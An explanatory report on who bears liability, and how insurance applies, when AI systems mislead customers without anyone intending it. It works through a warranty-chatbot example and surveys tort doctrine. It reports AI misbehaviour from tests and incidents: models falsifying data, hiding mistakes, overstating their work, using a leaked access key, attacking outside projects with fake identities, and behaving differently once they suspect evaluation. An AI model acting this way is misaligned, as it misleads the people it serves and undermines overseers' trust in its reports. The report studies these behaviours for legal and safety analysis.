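# Liability and insurance for harm from AI deception that nobody intended

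## What does it mean for an AI system to deceive without intent?

AI systems that talk with the public sometimes lead people to believe false things, even though nobody at the companies behind them intended it. When someone loses money because of such a belief, liability law determines who must pay, and insurance determines whose funds cover the payment. Much of liability law developed around human speakers and depends on what the speaker knew or wanted, so it is awkward to apply to a machine.

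Suppose a retailer puts a customer support chatbot on its website that can look up orders and policies. The chatbot runs on another company's language model, and its training rewarded it for closing customer requests. A customer asks whether her warranty covers a repair, and the chatbot wrongly says it does. She relies on that answer, orders the repair, and has to pay $900 for it herself.

The customer bears the $900 loss unless a legal rule moves it to someone else. It could move to the retailer, which is the deployer, the company that puts the model to work with customers or the public. It could also move to the model's maker, which is the developer, the company that trains or fine-tunes the model (fine-tuning is further training for a particular job). A retailer that fine-tunes the model on its own tickets is a developer too. An insurer may insure either company. Nobody at either company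 scripted the answer or hoped for it, and it is unclear whether the agent can hope for anything.

### Rival definitions

On the traditional account, the agent lied to the customer only if it has beliefs and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. The statement need not actually be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner sends his captors to a cemetery where he is sure his comrade is not hiding. The comrade is there, but the prisoner has still lied because he meant to deceive them.

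Deceiving is traditionally defined as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Read strictly, this definition makes "deception without intent" a contradiction. Many philosophers accept this and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Others hold that people can deceive by mistake. The philosopher Thomas Carson relaxed a different part of the definition, in a way that matters for machines. For him, deceivers need not believe the statement is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, Carson would say Michael has deceived her.

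In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) call a system deceptive if it causes false beliefs in a systematic way and those beliefs help it reach some outcome other than the truth. A system can fit this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. "Systematic" excludes falsehoods that a system produces by accident. Their leading example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of its data and meant it to be largely honest. But in the game records, Park and colleagues found that CICERO, playing France, promised to defend England in the North Sea after it had agreed with Germany to invade there. They also respond to the objections that language models merely play roles, or merely predict the next word without understanding it. They reply that some roles and some predictions still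 leave people with false beliefs, and that this pattern can be observed whether or not machines have minds.

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, borrowed their model from the study of animal signals. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if:

1. *A* brings the signaller an actual or potential gain;
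2. *A* is a rational response to *X*;
3. *X* is out of line with what the signaller believes.

In the warranty case, the signal is the agent's answer, *X* is the customer's belief that the repair will cost her nothing, *A* is her decision to end the chat and order it, and the gain is a closed ticket. The gain need not go to the retailer, which may lose a customer as a result. The third condition is the weakest, because Chen and colleagues want to avoid claims about machine minds but compare the receiver's belief with the signaller's "belief". In their summary they compare it with reality instead, which is the version an outsider can check.

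Another approach keeps intent but makes it testable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under a different action would make that action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed whatever he did, so the car's destruction is a side effect, even though he foresees it.

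*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates an earlier definition of deception, by Ward and three co-authors, that relies on the same test. An agent deceives a second agent about a proposition if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the first does not believe it is true. Under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would act differently if it had observed the proposition to be false.

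### One false answer, three processes

The agent's answer looks the same on the screen whatever produced it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts and fill the gap with plausible text. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The warranty answer can have much the same causes.

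A deceptive output may be a random error, unconnected to the agent's goal. Language models often choose each next word by a weighted draw, so a model can assign a high probability to the right answer and still output the wrong one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a machine that flips two coins, one for whether it will trade on inside information and one for whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine states that it will trade and will not admit it. This output looks deceptive, but nothing in the machine selected it for its effect on anyone. A support agent with faults of this kind will also tell some customers that their warranty excludes repairs it covers.

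The false answer may instead be a rewarded habit. Training scored the agent on closed tickets, and "yes, that's covered" closed them faster than "no", so the agent's errors now tend toward saying yes. This can happen without any stage of its processing registering that the warranty excludes this repair. Chen and colleagues give three signs that distinguish such a habit from a mistake that happened to benefit the system: the false signal grows more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what receivers believe and do. The customer can't check for these signs because each requires evidence from many conversations and she has only her own.

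The last possibility is a contradicted statement. The agent looks up the warranty, its reasoning treats the repair as not covered, and it tells the customer that the repair is covered. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a similar test called KnownLieBench. The model first answers a neutral question about what the company owes a customer, using the policy and the customer's record, and the test counts only the cases it answers correctly. The same model then serves that customer under a private business incentive that never mentions lying. Some models then denied what they had just confirmed, while others almost never did. In most of these scenarios the agent withholds something the company owes, whereas the warranty agent promises something the company doesn't owe. The neutral answer also shows only that the model could reach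 the truth, not what happened inside it when it wrote the denial.

A model's written reasoning sometimes contradicts what it has told someone. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6 this AI just passed the vending machine test* reports on a simulated business in which Anthropic's model was told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. The model agreed to refund a customer for an out-of-date Snickers bar, then reasoned that it "could skip the refund entirely, since every dollar matters". Such reasoning is still imperfect evidence of intent, because it does not always match the process that produced the model's output.

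*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, uses a stricter definition than most of those above. It requires a deceiver to mislead while privately holding an accurate view of the facts. The three processes are classified under these definitions as follows.

| Definition | Random error | Rewarded habit | Contradicted statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional lying (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | No | No | Only if the system has beliefs and intentions |
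| Park and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, as part of a pattern |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes, if it recurs and tracks the gain | Yes, on the same terms |
| Ward's definition, in Starace and colleagues | No | Depends on whether the agent adapts | Yes, if the agent makes it for its effect |
| *Lessons from a Chimp* | No | Only if the system also represents the right answer | Yes |

A worked example clarifies the doubtful entry for Ward's definition, which treats an outcome as intended if guaranteeing it would make the truthful answer score as well as the false one. Suppose an agent scores 1 for a closed ticket and 0 for an open one, and that the false answer closes the ticket while the truth leaves it open. If the ticket were guaranteed to close either way, the truth would also score 1, so the agent intended to close the ticket. If the customer were guaranteed to believe she was covered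 whatever the agent wrote, she would stop asking and the ticket would close. The truth would again score 1, so the agent intended her false belief as a means of closing the ticket. If she were guaranteed to lose $900 either way, the truthful answer would still leave the ticket open and score 0, so her loss was a side effect. In this thin sense, an agent can intend the false belief without intending the harm.

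But the calculation assumes an agent that adjusts its behaviour to its score, and a trained habit may not adjust. If the agent still says yes when the answer can no longer affect the ticket, the falsehood serves no purpose, so it does not count as intentional under the test. Such an agent looks more like Michael at the bridge. It says yes whether or not the warranty applies, so its answer is not evidence of what it believes about the warranty.

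When a system contradicts itself, the dispute is about whether a machine can believe anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps us predict what it does. A stricter view requires an internal structure that expresses the belief. On the pragmatic view, if an agent answers a question correctly when it has no incentive to answer either way, and later denies that answer when it has an incentive to do so, it can reasonably be said to believe what it denies.

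Shkolnikov objects that Park's definition, while useful for classifying risks, is too coarse to explain why a model produced a falsehood. That seems right, but it hardly matters to the customer, whose loss is the same under every explanation. A workable term for liability therefore needs to identify a pattern of behaviour rather than a mental state. Functional deception is behaviour by an AI system that systematically produces false beliefs in people and serves the goal that someone trained or told it to pursue, whatever its mental states. The term covers rewarded habits and contradicted statements that form a pattern, but not random errors, even though these can cost a customer just as much.

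### Nobody intended it, or nobody knew

Intent and knowledge are different conditions, though people often confuse them. Intent is what someone was trying to do, and knowledge is the information they had. Suppose the developer's tests before release show that the model overstates warranty cover when it is rewarded for closing tickets, and the developer ships it anyway to meet a deadline. Somebody knew that customers would lose money, even though nobody wanted them to.

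Each condition also needs a separate answer for the system, the developer and the deployer. "Nobody intended it" here means that no person at either company aimed to create the false belief, though the agent may still have intended it in Ward's sense. Knowledge is harder to assign because it can be divided among them. The developer may know the model's general tendency but never have seen this warranty, while the retailer's staff know the warranty but have not read the chat. Only the agent had access to both the policy and the question. Whether its data count as the retailer's knowledge is a question of attribution, which means treating an AI system's statement, or its apparent knowledge, as that of a person or company. Knowledge can also change over time, so a retailer that knew nothing in March may know a good deal by June, after fifty complaints.

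The law can treat knowledge of a consequence as intent if the knowledge is strong enough. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the example of a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that their deaths are virtually certain if the bomb goes off, and English criminal law lets a jury find that he intended them. Ward's test would class the deaths as a side effect. Ashton adds that wilful blindness, a deliberate refusal to find out, can sometimes count as knowledge. He also says that proof that an algorithm intended something would not prove that its owner did, though it might be useful evidence about the owner's state of mind.

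### The terms of liability and insurance

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages. According to a chapter from NYU Law, American tort law recognises three basic types of conduct that give rise to liability: intentional torts, negligence and strict liability.

The most relevant intentional tort is deceit, or fraud. It requires a false statement that someone made knowingly or recklessly and intended another person to rely on. If nobody at the retailer or the developer had the required state of mind, the customer's deceit claim is likely to fail, although courts differ over what counts as knowing.

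Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The customer would argue, for instance, that the retailer measured how fast the agent closed tickets but never checked whether its answers about warranties were true. She need not show that anyone knew the answer was false, but she must identify a step that a careful company would have taken and show that it would have prevented her loss. Her argument is good if the answer came from a rewarded habit of saying yes, because routine checks could have exposed that habit. It is poor if the answer was a random error and even careful companies have some.

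Strict liability does not depend on intent, knowledge or lack of care, but it is not automatic. For defective products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a claimant generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than a consumer can. Contract and consumer law give the customer other ways to recover her money, some of which also don't require proof of fault.

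Liability rules serve two purposes, and they can achieve one without the other. They compensate people for past harm, such as the customer's lost $900, and they deter future harm if the prospect of paying changes what companies do. Suppose the agent misleads 1,000 customers a year, each of whom loses $900, and retraining it would cost $200,000. A company that expects to pay the full $900,000 has a strong reason to retrain. If only one customer in ten ever claims, the company pays $90,000, so leaving the agent as it is costs less than retraining, even though the customers who claimed are compensated. Where no affordable measure would reduce the errors, strict liability compensates the victims but gives the company little reason to do anything except use the agent less.

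A liability insurer promises, in return for a premium, to pay what its policyholder becomes legally liable to pay others, up to a limit and subject to exclusions, the terms that remove kinds of loss from the cover. It usually also promises to pay for the policyholder's legal defence. It promises the customer nothing directly, so if no rule makes the retailer or the developer liable, their insurers owe nothing and she bears the $900 loss. Intent matters here too, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. A retailer that ignored fifty complaints may find it hard to show that it expected no harm. Insurance also changes deterrence, because once an insurer pays for the misled customers, the retailer has less reason to retrain its agent (a problem that insurers call moral hazard), unless the premium rises as the agent's record worsens.

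## How often do AI systems mislead people?

It makes a large difference whether the retailer's agent misleads one customer in ten or one in a hundred thousand. A court that asks whether the retailer took reasonable care will want to know what routine checks would have found, and an insurer has to estimate how many customers will claim. Published rates range from over 90% to under 0.1%, mainly because testers count different things. Nearly all come from tests and simulations rather than conversations with customers.

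### Guessing

An agent can mislead a customer by answering when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in six domains that include law, health and business. A model may answer each question or decline it. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The rate excludes right answers, so it describes only what a model does when it doesn't answer correctly.

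In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put this rate at 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest reasoning setting. In Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current since October, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%.

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining, so a rate of 51% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark, answering 79% of questions correctly, with a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it fails to get right. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but would be useless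 at a support desk.

The share of all answers that are wrong is closer to what a customer faces, although AA-Omniscience tests recall of difficult facts and the retailer's agent can look up the warranty. That share has fallen quickly. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current leading model scores 67 even though the questions are harder, since the October revision removed those that had become too easy.

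### Contradicting what the model knows

A wrong answer may still be honest if the model has no better one to give. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty measure only accuracy. Their test first elicits what a model takes to be true, then pressures it to say otherwise and counts the contradictions. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models at the time did well on ordinary truthfulness benchmarks but still showed what Ren and colleagues call a substantial propensity to lie under pressure.

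When nobody intended the deception, it matters what kind of pressure a benchmark puts on the model. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses MASK, the benchmark has more than 1,500 hand-curated examples in six categories. In one category, the system prompt (a deployer's standing instructions to the model) privately supplies the facts and encourages the model to give the user a false account. Another category asks for disinformation. A model that fails these examples has gone along with someone who wanted a falsehood, but nobody at the retailer wanted one. KnownLieBench is closer to the warranty case because it gives the model a business incentive without mentioning lying.

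OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports newer tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo gave models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. After falsifying labels, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a human who asked about it, or withheld a correction. It falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

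### Hidden mistakes and overstated work

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models, all from training runs or unreleased research models. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes two that are directly relevant to deception. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so, and put them in the summaries that carry a long task over from one instance of the model to the next. Another model, looking for earnings figures, used a leaked access key it had found online, still failed to find the figures, and made them up.

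These cases show that the behaviour occurs, but little else. OpenAI warned against treating them as evidence of how often it happens, according to Global Market News' *OpenAI Model Told Itself It Was ‘Freed’ From Human Control* (2026). METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had already noted in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it reasoned that a company able to catch such lapses would probably catch worse ones too.

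According to the system card, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, for instance by claiming checks it had never run. When a task required a web search and the search tool was broken, Sol failed to disclose the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour. The ratios are good evidence that Astra improved on Sol, but little evidence of how often either model misleads a user.

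OpenAI also tried to estimate what would happen in ordinary work. It took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last turn of the conversation. Another AI system simulated the tools they called, and an automated monitor graded the results for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's tasks and 0.135% of Sol's at severity 3 or above, a level meant for acts such as deleting data without approval. It flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's at severity 1 or 2.

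The lower severity grades deserve more attention here than OpenAI's summary gives them. They include several kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI's examples of low severity are overstated confidence and exaggerated success. That grading makes sense for a software engineer, who will discover the error when running the code. But a customer who is wrongly assured that her warranty covers a repair has no similar test to run before she orders it, and could lose $900 as a result.

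### Simulated customers and counterparties

The evidence closest to the warranty case is the weakest measure of how often AI systems mislead people. *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* (Nair, 2026) describes a May 2026 study from New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement. In commercial simulations, AI agents misrepresented product defects, fabricated company policies and coordinated prices without being instructed to. The retailer's customer received something close to a fabricated policy. Nair's account is evidence that such deception can happen, but it cannot show how often, because it reports neither how many simulations the researchers ran nor what share involved deception. Nair also concludes from the agents' written reasoning that they were developing intent of their own, but such reasoning cannot establish that.

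The Astra system card also reports actual rates from tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran in a different setting. The institute gave the model simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, and its methods included inventing fake identities to deceive their developers. It made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These counts cover attacks of every kind, so they are not a rate of deception.

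A change of wording cut the attacks about thirtyfold, and in Apollo's test a longer explanation eliminated the false labels. Rates measured this way therefore depend on both the model and its instructions. Two retailers could license the same model and have very different numbers of misled customers if only one told its agent to quote the warranty text before promising anything.

### How training rewards false answers

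In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chen and colleagues list three sources of deceptive habits: imitation of deceptive text in the training data, a scoring rule that misses what its designers wanted, and a goal that fitted the training tasks but not later ones. The second, which they call reward misspecification, applies to an agent trained to close tickets.

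Suppose a warranty covers four out of five repairs that customers ask about, and an AI agent tells them whether theirs is covered. A ticket closes 90% of the time after a yes and 60% of the time after a no, because people who hear no tend to argue. An agent that always tells the truth closes 84% of its tickets (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%), while an agent that always says yes closes 90%. Training on closed tickets therefore pushes the model towards saying yes, even for the one repair in five that isn't covered. This can happen without anyone instructing the model to mislead, because the developer's score doesn't measure whether answers are true.

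Scoring can favor truthful answers without much checking. When a repair is excluded, a false yes earns 0.9 points on average and a truthful no earns 0.6. If staff review a random tenth of all tickets and deduct more than 3 points for each false yes they find, the expected deduction exceeds the 0.3-point difference, so the truthful answer scores better on average.

Guessing has a similar explanation. If a scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by declining. If the rule also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, as the AA-Omniscience net score does, the same guess loses 0.4 points on average.

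According to the forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model came to flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew an update it had released. Users had rewarded answers they liked, but nobody had asked for flattery. The episode suggests that training on the ratings caused the flattery, but there was no otherwise identical model trained without them for comparison.

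Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI started from the idea that a model can learn to put earning rewards ahead of its instructions, and may then lie or hide its failures. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how they fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking with a reward for confessing its violations when a particular prompt asked it to. The model then disclosed, on request, what it had done wrong in its latest response. Changing the reward changed how the model reported on its own conduct, which fits the account above. But the experiment tested a remedy, so it does not prove that a reward for approval or closed tickets caused the concealment. A confession would also help the customer only if the retailer asked for it and read it before she ordered the repair.

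### From a test rate to a loss

Results from tests given to both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show how much the measured rate of misleading behavior depends on what the tester counted.

| What the tester counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 92% | 51% | Artificial Analysis |
| Runs with falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% | Apollo Research, in OpenAI |
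| Coding tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | OpenAI |
| Coding tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% | OpenAI |

None of these rates applies directly to a retailer's website. Some of the tests probably overstate the problem, because their designers picked tasks that invite misbehaviour and removed the usual safeguards. Others may understate it, because models increasingly detect that they are being tested. In 41.1% and 50.6% of Apollo's samples at two high reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model. Even in OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks, Astra expressed this suspicion 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations.

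A rate measured across many answers also does not establish what caused the one answer at issue in a lawsuit. If a model overstates warranty cover in 4% of conversations, the disputed answer may have come from a habit rewarded in training or from a random error.

Insurers care about losses, and most false statements don't cause any. Suppose an AI agent answers 100,000 warranty questions a year and wrongly says a repair is covered in 4% of them. If a quarter of those 4,000 customers then pay $900 for a repair they would otherwise have declined, they lose $900,000 in total. If only one in twenty does, the total is $180,000. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the losses differ by a factor of five. To set a premium, an insurer would also need to estimate how many of these customers would claim.

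The numbers also go out of date quickly. Astra came out about ten weeks after METR's June report on Sol and had a little over half Sol's hallucination rate, so a retailer that switched models midway through a one-year policy would have changed the risk its insurer had agreed to bear. Fine-tuning on the retailer's own tickets could then raise or lower that risk. Developers also revise their figures. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post first gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed later the same day. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Variation of that size cannot explain the gap between 4.2% and the 51% that Artificial Analysis reported for the same model, so the two hallucination rates must measure different things.

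A retailer can learn more from its own records than from any of the evidence above. If staff compare 1,000 randomly chosen warranty answers with the warranty itself and find 40 false promises, the rate is 4%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. That estimate reflects the retailer's own agent, instructions and customers.

### What incident records contain

Records of real incidents are a limited guide to losses because they depend on what companies notice and disclose. METR used an AI agent to search public documents for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and included every individual incident described in enough detail, leaving out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the incidents included, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, while companies taking part in a METR assessment supplied two more anonymously. Anthropic had published more, so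 these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

At least one company kept an incident to itself. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. It released those rules with the six cases of September 16. They should make the record more complete, although OpenAI still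 decides what it reports.

Catalogues of this kind contain almost no financial information. Their entries describe what a model did, mostly inside the company that built it. They omit the number of conversations in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. A $900 repair bill would appear in such a catalogue only if the customer realised the agent had misinformed her, complained, and found someone willing to publish the details. Many customers would pay the bill, assuming they had misread the warranty.

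## Must someone have known the statement was false?

Suppose the customer who paid $900 for her repair learns from her warranty that the agent misinformed her, and the retailer refuses to refund her. She can sue over the false statement itself. *Misrepresentation and Third Persons* (Prosser, 1966) divides this area of law by the speaker's state of mind. A speaker who knew the statement was false, or didn't care whether it was, commits deceit. One who believed it but took too little care may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. In some American states, a speaker who was honest and careful may still have to pay for innocent misrepresentation. In general, the less the customer has to prove about the speaker's state of mind, the fewer situations the rule covers and the less money she can recover.

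### Deceit

The House of Lords, then the highest English court, set the modern test in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company had wrongly told investors that it had the right to use steam power instead of horses, and an investor who had bought shares because of the statement sued. He lost because the judges accepted that the directors had honestly believed what they wrote, even though they had no reasonable grounds for it. To be liable for deceit, a speaker must have made the false statement knowingly, without believing it, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". An unreasonable belief still defeats the claim if it was honest, although a court may doubt that anyone really held it.

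Deceit does not require a wish to harm anyone. Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation* reprints *Nielsen v. Adams* (1986), in which a man buying a house in Nebraska asked the seller whether she had had water problems elsewhere in the basement. She said, "Absolutely not." Years of leaks had rotted the wooden studs behind the panelling. She admitted concealing earlier leaks but said she thought the problem was fixed. The jury found for her after the trial judge listed "intent to deceive" as something the buyer had to prove on top of her knowledge or recklessness. Nebraska's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The buyer had to prove that she knew the statement was false or made it recklessly, and that she meant him to rely on it, but not that she had a bad motive.

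The retailer therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that nobody there wanted to mislead customers. But to succeed in deceit, the customer must prove scienter, which means knowing that the statement was false or being reckless about whether it was true. No employee saw the agent's answer, and the staff presumably assumed that its answers were right. Unless she can show otherwise, her deceit claim fails, even if the agent's reasoning treated the repair as excluded.

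American courts extend scienter to people who know that they don't know whether their statement is true. According to Prosser, someone who states a fact positively, while aware of having no sufficient basis for it, deceives the listener about how much the speaker knows. If Michael assured Gertrude that a bridge was safe when he had no idea whether it was, he would have the necessary scienter.

### Negligent misrepresentation

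After *Derry*, English courts generally gave no remedy for a careless statement that caused pure economic loss, meaning financial loss not caused by bodily injury or damage to property. The House of Lords changed this in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), where one bank had given another a free reference about a client's credit. The judges held that a careless speaker could owe damages for financial loss if there was a "special relation" between the parties. They largely disagreed about what that relation was, and the bank that gave the reference won anyway because it had disclaimed responsibility. Prosser attributed the courts' caution to a fear of losses far out of proportion to the defendant's fault, since one careless statement can reach any number of people.

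The usual American rule comes from § 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements to summarize the common law, and courts often adopt them. South Carolina Bar's *Negligent Misrepresentation* (2021) quotes the rule, which covers a person who, in the course of business, supplies false information "for the guidance of others in their business transactions". That person is liable for financial loss caused by justifiable reliance on the information if they failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it.

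The retailer probably owed the customer a duty of care, because courts readily find one when someone answers a question in the course of business. In one of Prosser's examples, by contrast, a bystander who guesses the weight of a tombstone owes only an honest answer.

The phrase "their business transactions" is a problem for her, because a repair to her own washing machine isn't business. Insurance Journal's *Negligent Misrepresentation* (2000) describes a Tennessee case in which a man secretly filmed sexual encounters after hearing that an acquaintance's lawyer saw nothing wrong with it. He had to pay damages and sued the lawyer. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that non-clients can sue a lawyer for negligent misrepresentation, but only over guidance for a business transaction. On that reading, a landlord whom the agent misled about a washing machine in a rented flat would have a better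 claim than a homeowner given the same answer.

The agent's wording could also matter, because a false promise about future conduct will not support the claim, according to the legal practice guide *Negligent Misrepresentation*. "Your warranty covers this repair" is a statement of fact because it describes an existing document, but "We'll pay for this repair" is a promise, which she would probably need to enforce as a contract.

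English law helps her somewhat if she ordered the repair from the retailer itself. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business whose false statement led a customer into a contract with it must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The retailer would have to produce its tests of the agent, and she wouldn't have to find the flaw herself.

### Innocent misrepresentation

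Courts had long allowed people to undo a contract that rested on a basic mistake, including one caused by the other side's honest misstatement. Some American courts also awarded damages for such misstatements. Prosser counted about eighteen that did so in sales and rentals, generally against defendants with a financial interest in the statement. Section 552C of the *Restatement (Second)* adopted this rule. Its official comment, quoted in an opinion in *Epple v. Clark*, describes strict liability for misstating a material fact to another person "in a sale, rental or exchange transaction". According to the Connecticut court in *Orsini Imports, Inc. v. Marciano* (2001), a seller of goods can likewise breach an express warranty regardless of the seller's state of mind or care.

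Of the three claims, only this one clearly covers a random error by a carefully tested agent. But it does not cover the customer, because the agent answered her after the sale and the repair is a service.

Even if a court extended the rule to cover her, she would probably recover nothing. Damages under § 552C are the value of what the claimant gave in the transaction minus the value of what she received and still has. She paid $900 and, if the work was done properly, has a repair worth about $900. The difference is zero, although she would never have ordered the repair if the agent had told her the truth. Another customer might ask, before buying a $700 washing machine, whether the warranty covers the motor. If the agent wrongly says yes, and the machine is worth $620 with its real warranty, that customer recovers only $80, even if the motor later fails and costs $300 to replace.

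### Who made the statement?

A machine can't be a defendant, so each of these claims must be against a person or company that made the statement. On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes guidance on how English law applies to new technology, issued a legal statement on this and other questions about harm from AI. Six barristers drafted it with the help of an expert group. Whittaker, a member of that group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it concerns people who did not set out to cause harm. The legal statement isn't binding, but Mishcon de Reya expects in *AI and liability* (2026) that English courts will consider it when such claims reach them.

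No English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). The Taskforce thinks the answer depends on how the company presents the system. According to a summary of the reasoning by the law firm Slaughter and May, if a business represents that the information on its website, including a chatbot's answers, has its authority, a court would probably treat the answers as the business's own. Someone who merely passes on output labelled as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

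The retailer's agent fits the first description because it answers under the retailer's name about the retailer's customers and warranties. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would help the retailer somewhat, as the disclaimer helped the bank in *Hedley Byrne*. But the notice would be less persuasive if the agent had just looked up the customer's order and told her that her repair was covered.

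The Taskforce doubts that a developer "makes a statement" to a chatbot's users at all, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that, under the Taskforce's January 2026 draft, a developer would generally owe those users a duty of care only if it knew that people were likely to act on the information for a known purpose. The maker of a general-purpose model is therefore much less exposed to liability than a company that builds a warranty agent to order.

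If the retailer made the statement, the customer still has to show carelessness. The Taskforce looks for it in the human decisions about design, testing and deployment that allowed the false answer, since the agent itself can't be careless. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists what a court may examine: which system the company deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it should have used AI at all. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. That defence looks weak when training rewarded closed tickets and the agent learned to say yes, since that is a predictable effect of the reward.

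The customer's position in the warranty case is roughly as follows.

| Claim | What she must prove about fault | Retailer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
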